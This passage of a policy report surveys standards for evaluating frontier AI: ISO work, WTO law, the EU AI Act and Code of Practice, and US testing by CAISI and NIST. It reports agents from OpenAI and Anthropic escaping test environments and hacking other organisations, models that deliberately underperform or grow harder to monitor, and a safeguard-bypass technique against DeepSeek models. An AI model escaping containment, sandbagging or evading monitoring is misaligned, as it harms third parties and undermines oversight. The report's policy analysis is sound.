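The most sensitive tests may stay out of ISO standards because they need to be kept secret. National members circulate drafts widely, and anyone can buy the finished standard, so a committee cannot print questions that reveal how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers could also train models on any published questions. A standard could still specify how evaluators should write, protect and replace secret questions, and what they must report about the results.

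### The Seoul standards summit

ISO, IEC and ITU held an International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. South Korea's standards agency hosted it, and more than 300 people from 65 countries were expected, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). On the first day the three bodies issued a joint text, the Seoul Statement, which is separate from the declaration that political leaders signed in the same city in May 2024.

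The statement contains four commitments, according to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025). The first is to build "socio-technical dimensions" into standards. The trade association techUK, which attended, describes this as reflecting how people develop, deploy and experience AI in real settings. The second is to better understand how standards and human rights affect each other. The other two are to make the community of participants more inclusive and to cooperate across the public and private sectors on building skills.

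The first commitment could improve tests of advanced AI, since the UN panel also wants evaluators to look at models and their users together. But the three bodies did not announce a standard for such tests or a date for one. ITU's standards director reported the outcome to the organisation's advisory group the following month in *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (ITU, 2026).

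The Compact's request for cooperation on AI standards has reached stage two on the five-stage scale, because three established bodies have publicly taken it up. It has gone further on management and vocabulary, where there are now published standards and certificates. The UN texts are still at stage one on tests of dangerous abilities.

### When trade law requires a standard

The World Trade Organization (WTO) sent representatives to Seoul too, according to the Council of Europe. Voluntary international standards can acquire legal force across borders mainly through WTO law. Under Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that writes a technical regulation must use relevant international standards, including those that are nearly complete, "as a basis" for it. The government may depart from a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate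 aim, such as safety.

The rule has worked in other fields. The EU once reserved the name "sardines" for one species, although an international food standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier such as "Pacific". Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's appeal judges decided that the EU had not used the standard as a basis for its regulation.

The rule is harder to apply to advanced AI models because the agreement covers goods, and most people use frontier models over the internet, which looks more like a service. The separate WTO agreement on services has a weaker provision on international standards. A robot or medical device that contains an AI model is clearly a good, but the status of a downloaded model is unsettled. The EU notified other WTO members of its draft AI Act under the goods agreement in 2021, so it evidently thought that agreement might cover at least part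 of the law.

There must also be a relevant standard to use. A country that required tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons could not base them on an ISO standard, because ISO has none for this. Another government might cite ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how a company runs itself, not what a model can do, so the first country could reasonably call it ineffective for its purpose.

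The July 2026 guide from the network of national institutes would probably not count as an international standard under WTO rules either. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the appeal judges held that such a standard must come from a body open to all WTO members, and the Network has ten selected members. If governments wanted its method to count in trade law, they could submit it to ISO and IEC. The legal pressure would still be limited, because the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019 and a government that loses a case can now leave it unresolved by appealing.

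### Three years to write, months to go out of date

Critics of the ISO route say it is too slow for advanced AI, and the numbers support them. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become roughly 35 to 500 times longer in the three years it takes to write a standard.

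Benchmarks become outdated just as fast. The best models correctly answered 36% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, in 2023 and about 95% by 2026. A committee that chose GPQA Diamond as its standard test in 2023 would have published the standard at about the time the test stopped distinguishing between the best models.

ISO and IEC have quicker options. A technical specification can skip the vote of all national members and needs approval from two-thirds of the committee's voting participants, while a publicly available specification needs only a simple majority. ISO can also publish the result of an open workshop, sometimes within a year. But fewer countries have approved such documents. Even a year is long enough for the tasks in that study to become three to eight times longer.

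Formal votes also account for only part of the delay, because specialists need time to agree on methods under any procedure. The Network has ten members and holds no national ballots, yet its guide to one common kind of evaluation took 20 months.

The better reply is that a standard can leave out the test itself and include instructions for evaluators to draw new questions and to record and report their work as the Network's guide recommends. Those instructions would have been as sound in 2023 as they are now, and the questions could change every month without a new vote. The objection is therefore strong against fixed questions or pass marks in an ISO standard but weak against a standard method.

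### Who takes part

Rich countries and large companies can send more people to the committees and have more of the knowledge the committees need. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the panel. Costa Rica's co-chair argued in Geneva that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks people measure and which benchmarks they accept. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) finds that the concentration of AI limits other countries' ability to shape standards.

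There is less direct evidence about the committees. A UN trade agency found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were outside the major discussions of AI governance, but that figure does not cover standards committees. SC 42 has roughly 40 voting member countries, including a few in Africa, so most countries have no vote on its early drafts. ISO does not generally publish the names and employers of the experts in its working groups, so companies' influence is hard to measure. SC 42's first chair came from Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

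Defenders of the system point out that each national member has one vote, whatever its size, and that the quarter rule lets a coalition of small countries block a draft. ISO also pays for some delegates from developing countries to attend meetings and pairs their standards bodies with more experienced ones. ITU offers fellowships, and online meetings have made it cheaper to take part.

These measures help with attendance more than with expertise, since a travel grant does not pay for engineers or computing power. A delegate whose country has no laboratory for testing AI can vote against a poor method but would struggle to write a better one. In its account of the Geneva meetings, eTrade for all reports that developing countries need help with evaluations and procurement standards, and quotes the researcher Urvashi Aneja on their "lack of oversight capacity".

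Company influence is harder to avoid, since developers know their own models best. It does little harm in a standard on vocabulary, but in a standard on dangerous abilities, companies would be helping to write a test that their own products have to pass. The panel notes that the companies under evaluation already design most safety evaluation methods.

Wider participation would also improve the tests. The panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Safeguards designed for other patterns of use may not catch it, and a working group without anyone from the region might not think to test for it.

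## The European Union: standards tied to a binding law

A company can ignore an ISO standard without breaking any law, but some standards carry more weight in the European Union. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The standards are late, however. By early December 2026 only one, on quality management, had taken legal effect, and as of October the European Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Developers of those models can follow a voluntary code instead, and since August the Commission has been able to enforce the legal obligations the code covers.

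### How a standard gets its legal force

The lawmakers modelled this part of the Act on EU product safety rules, according to the journal article *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. They set general requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", and left the technical detail to standards bodies. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A standard for them goes through these steps:

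1. **Request.** The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European standards committees, for standards on particular subjects. Its request for the AI Act covers ten, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
2. **Drafting.** Experts nominated by national standards bodies write the text in a joint committee called JTC 21.
3. **Voting.** The national bodies comment and vote on the draft in an enquiry. Normally they vote again on the final text.
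4. **Assessment.** The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law.
5. **Publication.** If it does, the Commission lists the standard in the *Official Journal of the European Union*.
6. **Presumption of conformity.** From then on, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows a listed standard on accuracy. A regulator who thinks the software is too inaccurate then has to show why. The standard is legally voluntary, so the company may use its own methods instead, but then it has to convince the regulator that they are good enough.

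The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. If the company follows a standard on quality management, it still has to prove that its rankings are accurate.

### One standard by the end of 2026

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a revised one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. Euronews (2025) reported in April 2025 that the standards would not be ready until 2026.

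The first, EN 18286, covers quality management systems for companies that provide high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission listed it, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. In July, the two bodies wrote in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "this standard changes everything". They already called it a harmonised standard, although it did not provide a presumption of conformity until three months later.

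EN 18286 helps a company organise its procedures, records and responsibilities. Under the opening section's distinction, it is a standard for managing risk, not for measuring a model.

The other standards were still in development in October. Drafts on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, went to the national bodies for enquiry in May 2026. The logging draft was due at that stage in February 2025 and is due for publication on 30 May 2027, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard takes as long, companies will be able to rely on it from around the start of September 2027, only three months before the rules it supports begin to apply.

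### Why the standards were late

Much of the delay was built into the timetable. The European Commission based its 2023 request on its own proposal for the Act, because the EU's lawmakers were still negotiating the text. They published the final version on 12 July 2024, which left the committee about nine months until the first deadline. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop. The Commission's revised request of June 2025 gave the committee only two more months.

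The subject was also difficult because standards bodies, which are used to specifying how strong a cable must be, had to turn the protection of fundamental rights into technical requirements. They could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI and fits poorly with a law about the harm a product may do. *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, recommends using existing industry practice wherever possible. This would save time, but existing practice may fall short of what the law requires.

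In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a different shortcut, which lets them publish a draft without the final vote if the national bodies approve it at the enquiry. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. It saves months, but companies may have to use a standard with faults the experts already know about.

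Outsiders also find the drafting hard to follow. A complainant had questioned the transparency rules of CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is reasonable because these experts in effect decide what will count as obeying a law.

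### The new legal dates

The EU responded by postponing the rules through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It adopted them on 8 July 2026, and they came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give late standards as one reason for the change, and member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities as another.

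| Rules | Original start | Start since the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

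Bitkom had asked for 24 more months. Companies got 16 for the listed uses and 12 for regulated products.

The Commission originally proposed making the start of the high-risk rules depend on whether standards or other support were available. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates. That was probably wise, because company engineers do much of the drafting, and a movable date would have given their employers a reason not to hurry. But the rules may now apply before the standards exist. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported in January 2026 that the Commission was drafting guidelines in case that happens. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption as a harmonised standard.

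The postponement will have effects long after 2027. The high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that first sells its hiring software in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without complying. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendments also add to the standards bodies' work, since the Commission must now request further standards for products covered by both the AI Act and older safety laws.

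None of this affects the dates for general-purpose models. But the standards now in preparation won't help the developers of those models much, because the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems.

### Why general-purpose models have a code

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have regulated AI systems mainly by their intended use. A large language model has no single intended use, so Parliament and the member states added a separate chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The duties in that chapter applied from August 2025, a little over a year after the final text was published, which was too little time to develop a European standard.

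Lawmakers therefore provided for a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts started leading the drafting in autumn 2024, with contributions from more than 1,000 interested parties, and the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The experts missed their deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks but still finished in less than a year, whereas the first harmonised standard took almost three and a half years from request to legal effect.

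The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others.

A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. The Commission describes the Code as comparable to harmonised standards as a practical tool, but the European Parliament's briefing points out this difference, and the 2026 amendments confirm it. The amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal legal act.

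Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but no recognised standards body has published such protocols for the most serious risks. EU law therefore requires developers to test their models, which is stage five on this report's scale, while the method for testing is set out in a voluntary code, which is stage three.

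### What the Code requires of an evaluation

Signatories must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They promise evaluations that are at least state of the art. The methods may include benchmarks, red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and simulations. The Network's 2026 guide does not cover several of these methods.

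The detailed rules in Appendix 3 of the safety chapter require signatories to carry out evaluations with high scientific and technical rigour and to ensure that they have three qualities. The invented test from the opening section, in which a model looked for flaws in 200 short programs and succeeded at least once on 74% of them, shows what each quality means.

| Quality | Meaning | In the invented test |
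|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is sound for the test itself and free of errors in method | The 74% is misleading if the developer trained the model on the same programs |
| External validity | The result is a fair guide to what the model does outside the test | Success on short programs does not show that the model could break into a hospital's network |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | A second laboratory with the same programs, prompts and number of attempts also gets about 74% |

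A test can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, the three institutes in the Network's pilot could have reproduced Singapore's faulty mathematics score perfectly by running the same faulty code. External validity is the hardest to establish for severe risks, since nobody can check a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons against a real attack.

Other parts of Appendix 3 address common ways of underestimating a model's abilities. Evaluators must put as much skill and effort into drawing out those abilities as a realistic attacker would, and guard against a model that deliberately performs badly. The company must give them enough time, computing power and access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards. It must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has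 searched early and found nobody suitable.

The rule on outside evaluators goes further than the law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Act does not require third-party evaluations. In the United States, legislators in California and New York considered making such evaluations compulsory but dropped the idea, while Illinois adopted it.

The Code does not prescribe particular tests, metrics or pass marks, so two companies could follow Appendix 3 carefully and still publish scores that are not comparable. Each signatory defines its own levels of risk, as the companies promised to do in Seoul, although the Code requires these levels to be "measurable". A company must not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria.

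The main advance on Seoul is that a regulator sees the evidence. Before releasing a model, a signatory normally sends a report with its evaluation results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must include random samples of what the model was asked and how it responded. These samples let officials look for the kind of error that the Network's institutes found only by reading transcripts, which a reader of a published safety policy cannot do.

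The Commission has also begun to explain what the commitments mean in practice. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a legal analysis and a detailed checklist of who inside a company should oversee, own, monitor and check each risk. A similar checklist for Appendix 3 would be more useful for comparing models, because "high rigour" is at least as open to interpretation as "responsibility".

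### Who signed and who refused

More than two dozen companies had signed by the beginning of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, especially the rules on copyright. It must show by other means that it meets its duties on the subjects the other chapters cover.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The major Chinese developers were not on the list of signatories either.

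Meta's objection has some basis, since some of the Code's rules, such as the one on outside evaluators, go beyond what the Act requires. But even without signing the Code, Meta must still evaluate any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market, as the Act requires, and must persuade the AI Office that its own approach is adequate. The Paris declaration of November 2026, by contrast, has no effect on companies that did not join it. Amazon, Google and xAI were all absent from that declaration, but they have accepted the Code's rules on evaluation and are subject to the Act.

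### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now demand documents and information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or have the model withdrawn from the EU market.

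The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission can also impose fines for false answers or for refusing access to a model.

In other countries, the institutes that test models mostly depend on companies' consent, as Britain's has since the Bletchley summit. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office further powers, including the power to inspect business premises in the EU. These added powers apply to AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot that a company has built on its own model, but not to the model itself.

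### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not say which companies received the questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), a Swiss news report, covered the demand for answers on 12 October, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) followed two days later. The AI Office had first looked at documents that the companies supplied voluntarily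 and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Virkkunen said the questions covered security, "external evaluation" and how the companies monitored the use of their models.

In November the Commission went on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

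Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). At that point, it had not announced an evaluation of either company's models, a finding against them, or a fine.

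It is unclear whether the law covers these incidents, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed this in October. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market, and the agents escaped during testing. If this exemption covers the incidents, the Commission could act only once a company had released the model.

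The opposite view also has support in the text. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a company whose agents reached other people's computers might be said to have unintentionally tested in such conditions.

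The second reading fits the purpose of the law better, but the exemption is worded broadly, so a court may have to decide. If the exemption covers such tests, the EU can fine a company for poor evaluations of a product on the market but not for a dangerous accident in its laboratory.

Campaigners want the Commission to go further. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use every available measure, including fines and withdrawal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued for standards that industry develops alongside government oversight, because practice changes quickly (Borak (2026),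 in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*).

The EU's late standards support the companies' point about speed, but the campaigners' point about checking is stronger. Appendix 3 can require reproducible results, but somebody outside the company has to try to reproduce them.

### Did the declarations lead to the law?

The EU took part in the Hiroshima process, signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and now has binding rules on the evaluation of advanced AI. This makes it the obvious example for the view that declarations can become law.

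The dates count against a simple version of this claim:

- **April 2021:** the Commission proposes the AI Act, including its system of harmonised standards.
- **May 2023:** the Commission requests the standards, in the same month as the G7's Hiroshima summit.
- **June 2023:** the European Parliament adopts its negotiating position, in which developers of large "foundation models" must test for foreseeable risks and involve independent experts.
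- **30 October to 2 November 2023:** the G7 issues its code of conduct, and governments meet at Bletchley.
- **9 December 2023:** EU negotiators agree on the content of the Act.
- **May 2024:** companies make their commitments in Seoul.
- **July 2024:** the EU publishes the Act.
- **July 2025:** the Commission publishes the Code of Practice.

The standards system predates the declarations and follows older EU product law, so it does not derive from them. Parliament also wanted compulsory testing of large models before any declaration mentioned it. When the G7 issued its code, the Commission presented it as an international complement to the rules the EU was already finalising.

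But the declarations did influence the Act's content. Recital 110 lists systemic risks that "international approaches" had identified. Much of the list matches the G7 code almost word for word, including the risks of models copying themselves or training other models and of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". Negotiators agreed on the Act less than six weeks after the G7 published the code. Article 56 also requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it helps draw up codes of practice.

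The Code probably drew on the Seoul commitments, but this is harder to prove. Its signatories must write a safety framework, define levels of risk and hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable, which is close to what 16 companies had promised in Seoul 14 months earlier. But Anthropic had published a similar policy before either text existed, so the idea may have come as much from the companies as from the summit. CSIS found the same basic elements in the Code, the Seoul commitments and several American state laws, and describes the result as a "coevolution" between governments and companies.

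EU lawmakers seem to have taken a list of dangers from the declarations, and probably a model for company frameworks. The decision to legislate, the regulator and the fines did not come from the declarations. A government with no bill already under way could not expect the same result from signing them.

The EU now also seeks to shape international commitments. The Commission's president signed the Call for Control in September 2026, and Virkkunen says the EU is pursuing common rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. In those talks the EU can offer a working example of a legal duty to evaluate, but it does not yet have a European standard for how to carry out the evaluations.

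## The United States: voluntary testing and national guidance

Unlike the EU, the United States has no national law that requires developers to evaluate advanced AI. At Bletchley it accepted responsibility for testing models developed in its own territory, and it does this through voluntary agreements. A small centre at NIST has agreements with five leading companies. In August 2026 the White House also finished a scheme for testing how well new models can hack, but it has kept the method secret. NIST has released a public draft of a voluntary guide to evaluation. Most of the legal duties come from state laws, which leave the choice of tests to the companies.

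### From safety institute to standards centre

President Joe Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened, and placed it within NIST. The institute could not demand access to models, but in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access before and after release. Biden had separately ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report the results of their red-teaming. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The country therefore had a reporting duty close to stage five of this report's scale for less than 15 months.

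The U.S. AI Safety Institute also drafted guidance on how developers can manage the risk that people will deliberately misuse their models (*Guidelines*, 2024). Comments on the second draft closed in March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST, Lutnick told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. The centre would also assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name, but the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued.

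The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

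In the autumn the centre's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had told agencies on 29 September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### What the centre has tested

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When the evaluators used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ordinary differences in method are unlikely to explain so large a gap, but American developers may have trained their models to resist this well-known technique, and a newer one might have produced a smaller gap. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Chinese government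 narratives, though an American agency is unlikely to be neutral on that subject.

The centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The tests focus on cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and TRAINS, a group from several agencies, carries them out under the centre's supervision (*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*). The administration did not disclose the terms, so outsiders don't know how much time the evaluators get, or whether they can test a version with fewer safeguards, as the EU's code requires.

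A month later, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, members of Congress began asking why. The United States still tests models (stage four), but the public now learns less about the results than it did in 2025.

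Some results still come out through a partner. On 28 October, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre under a research agreement from February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions about processes that could make either a useful substance or a harmful one. Experts chose the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally right about 50% of the time, while the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error is about 4 points, so chance does not explain the difference.

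The models were better at chemistry than at judging risk. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts, and they usually answered even when they identified the knowledge as potentially harmful. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale wanted to learn how much a model helps a novice, but an accuracy score is only indirect evidence of that. Scale has kept the test questions private, so developers cannot easily train on them. Meta bought a large stake in Scale in 2025, which is one reason for someone else to check the scores.

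### NIST's guide to benchmark tests

The main American text on evaluation methods is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026 for technical staff at companies that develop, use or test AI. NIST divides the practices into three stages:

1. **Objectives and benchmarks.** Evaluators decide what they want to find out, then choose benchmarks that suit that purpose.
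2. **Running the tests.** They set up the evaluation and carry it out.
3. **Analysis and reporting.** They work out what the scores support and describe the results for others.

The Network's July guide (NAAIMES, 2026) refers readers to the American text for more on agents, including how to set up the closed environment an agent works in.

A companion paper, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics of the third stage and recommends a family of methods that NIST says can often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. In a simple version, the statistician estimates an ability *a* for each AI model and a difficulty *d* for each question. The probability of a correct answer is then 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)). A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. An evaluator who accounts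 for difficulty, which an ordinary average ignores, can tell more about how a model would do on new questions of the same kind, provided the statistical assumptions hold.

The comment period for AI 800-2 closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments, so only those released by their senders are easy to find. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised the attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and asked NIST to expand it.

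*NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment hosted on a Princeton computer science website, makes the more technical criticism that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective. In the opening section's invented test, for example, the model succeeded in 62% of trials but solved only 48% of the programs every time. NIST had acknowledged that many of its practices apply to properties other than capability, so it could adopt this suggestion without rewriting the whole guide.

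NIST has also started to run its own tests. Its AI Technology Evaluation, announced in July, uses data that developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Anyone whose model meets the technical requirements may submit it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will grow in four phases, and that NIST has warned against reading too much into early results from a small set of tasks. The programme could eventually give buyers comparable scores, but developers that expect to do badly can choose not to submit their models.

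### Offering drafts to the standards bodies

In 2025 NIST began a pilot project to speed up the work of standards bodies. NIST collects ideas from anyone who sends them, writes an early text called a "zero draft", and offers it to a standards body, whose members can revise it and vote under their usual rules. The first topics included documentation for models and datasets, and AI testing.

This should help with the slow early months, when committee members may disagree even about what a standard should cover. It also gives people who would never join a committee a chance to comment. But it doesn't shorten the votes, and committee members from other countries may not want to start from an American text. If a standard based on a 2025 outline takes the usual three years, it will appear in about 2028.

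The draft on testing only helps organisations design their own tests, so governments would still have no common test for frontier models even if ISO adopted the draft quickly.

### The executive order of June 2026

The administration became more interested in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered requiring government review before release. It then postponed a signing in late May after inviting company executives (Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

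Trump signed a nearly identical order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop the tests and design a voluntary scheme for early access. The table shows its main parts.

| Part of the scheme | Who decides | What the order leaves secret or open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of hacking ability | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agency CISA | The benchmarking process is classified |
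| Threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA, after consulting others | No public definition |
| Government access to a covered model | The developer, who may decline | Up to 30 days, on confidential terms |
| "Trusted partners" who get the model early | The developer and the government together | No selection criteria |

The 30 days are counted back from the date the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, not from the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January. According to TechTarget, the earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

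The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside it, although the NIST centre could still test that model under its own agreements. NIST has only a consulting role in the new scheme, through the commerce secretary. The order also bars using this part of it to require a licence or approval for new models.

The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order voluntary in form, but thinks it creates a significant process for reviewing models before release (Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026)). The government can also intervene without the order. On 12 June it used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it later intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company could therefore reasonably wonder what would happen if it refused to submit a model for review.

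### A secret method

The administration finished the voluntary testing scheme on 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that an official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report the results. Staff from the White House and the companies met the next day. *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements afterwards.

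Trump's order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework for cooperating with developers, so observers expected the framework to be published (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The White House decided to show it only to the companies involved, leaving American allies unaware of its contents too (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)).

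The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the freedom of information law. The government handed over 132 pages of records that month, according to the AI commentator Gary Marcus, who thought they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

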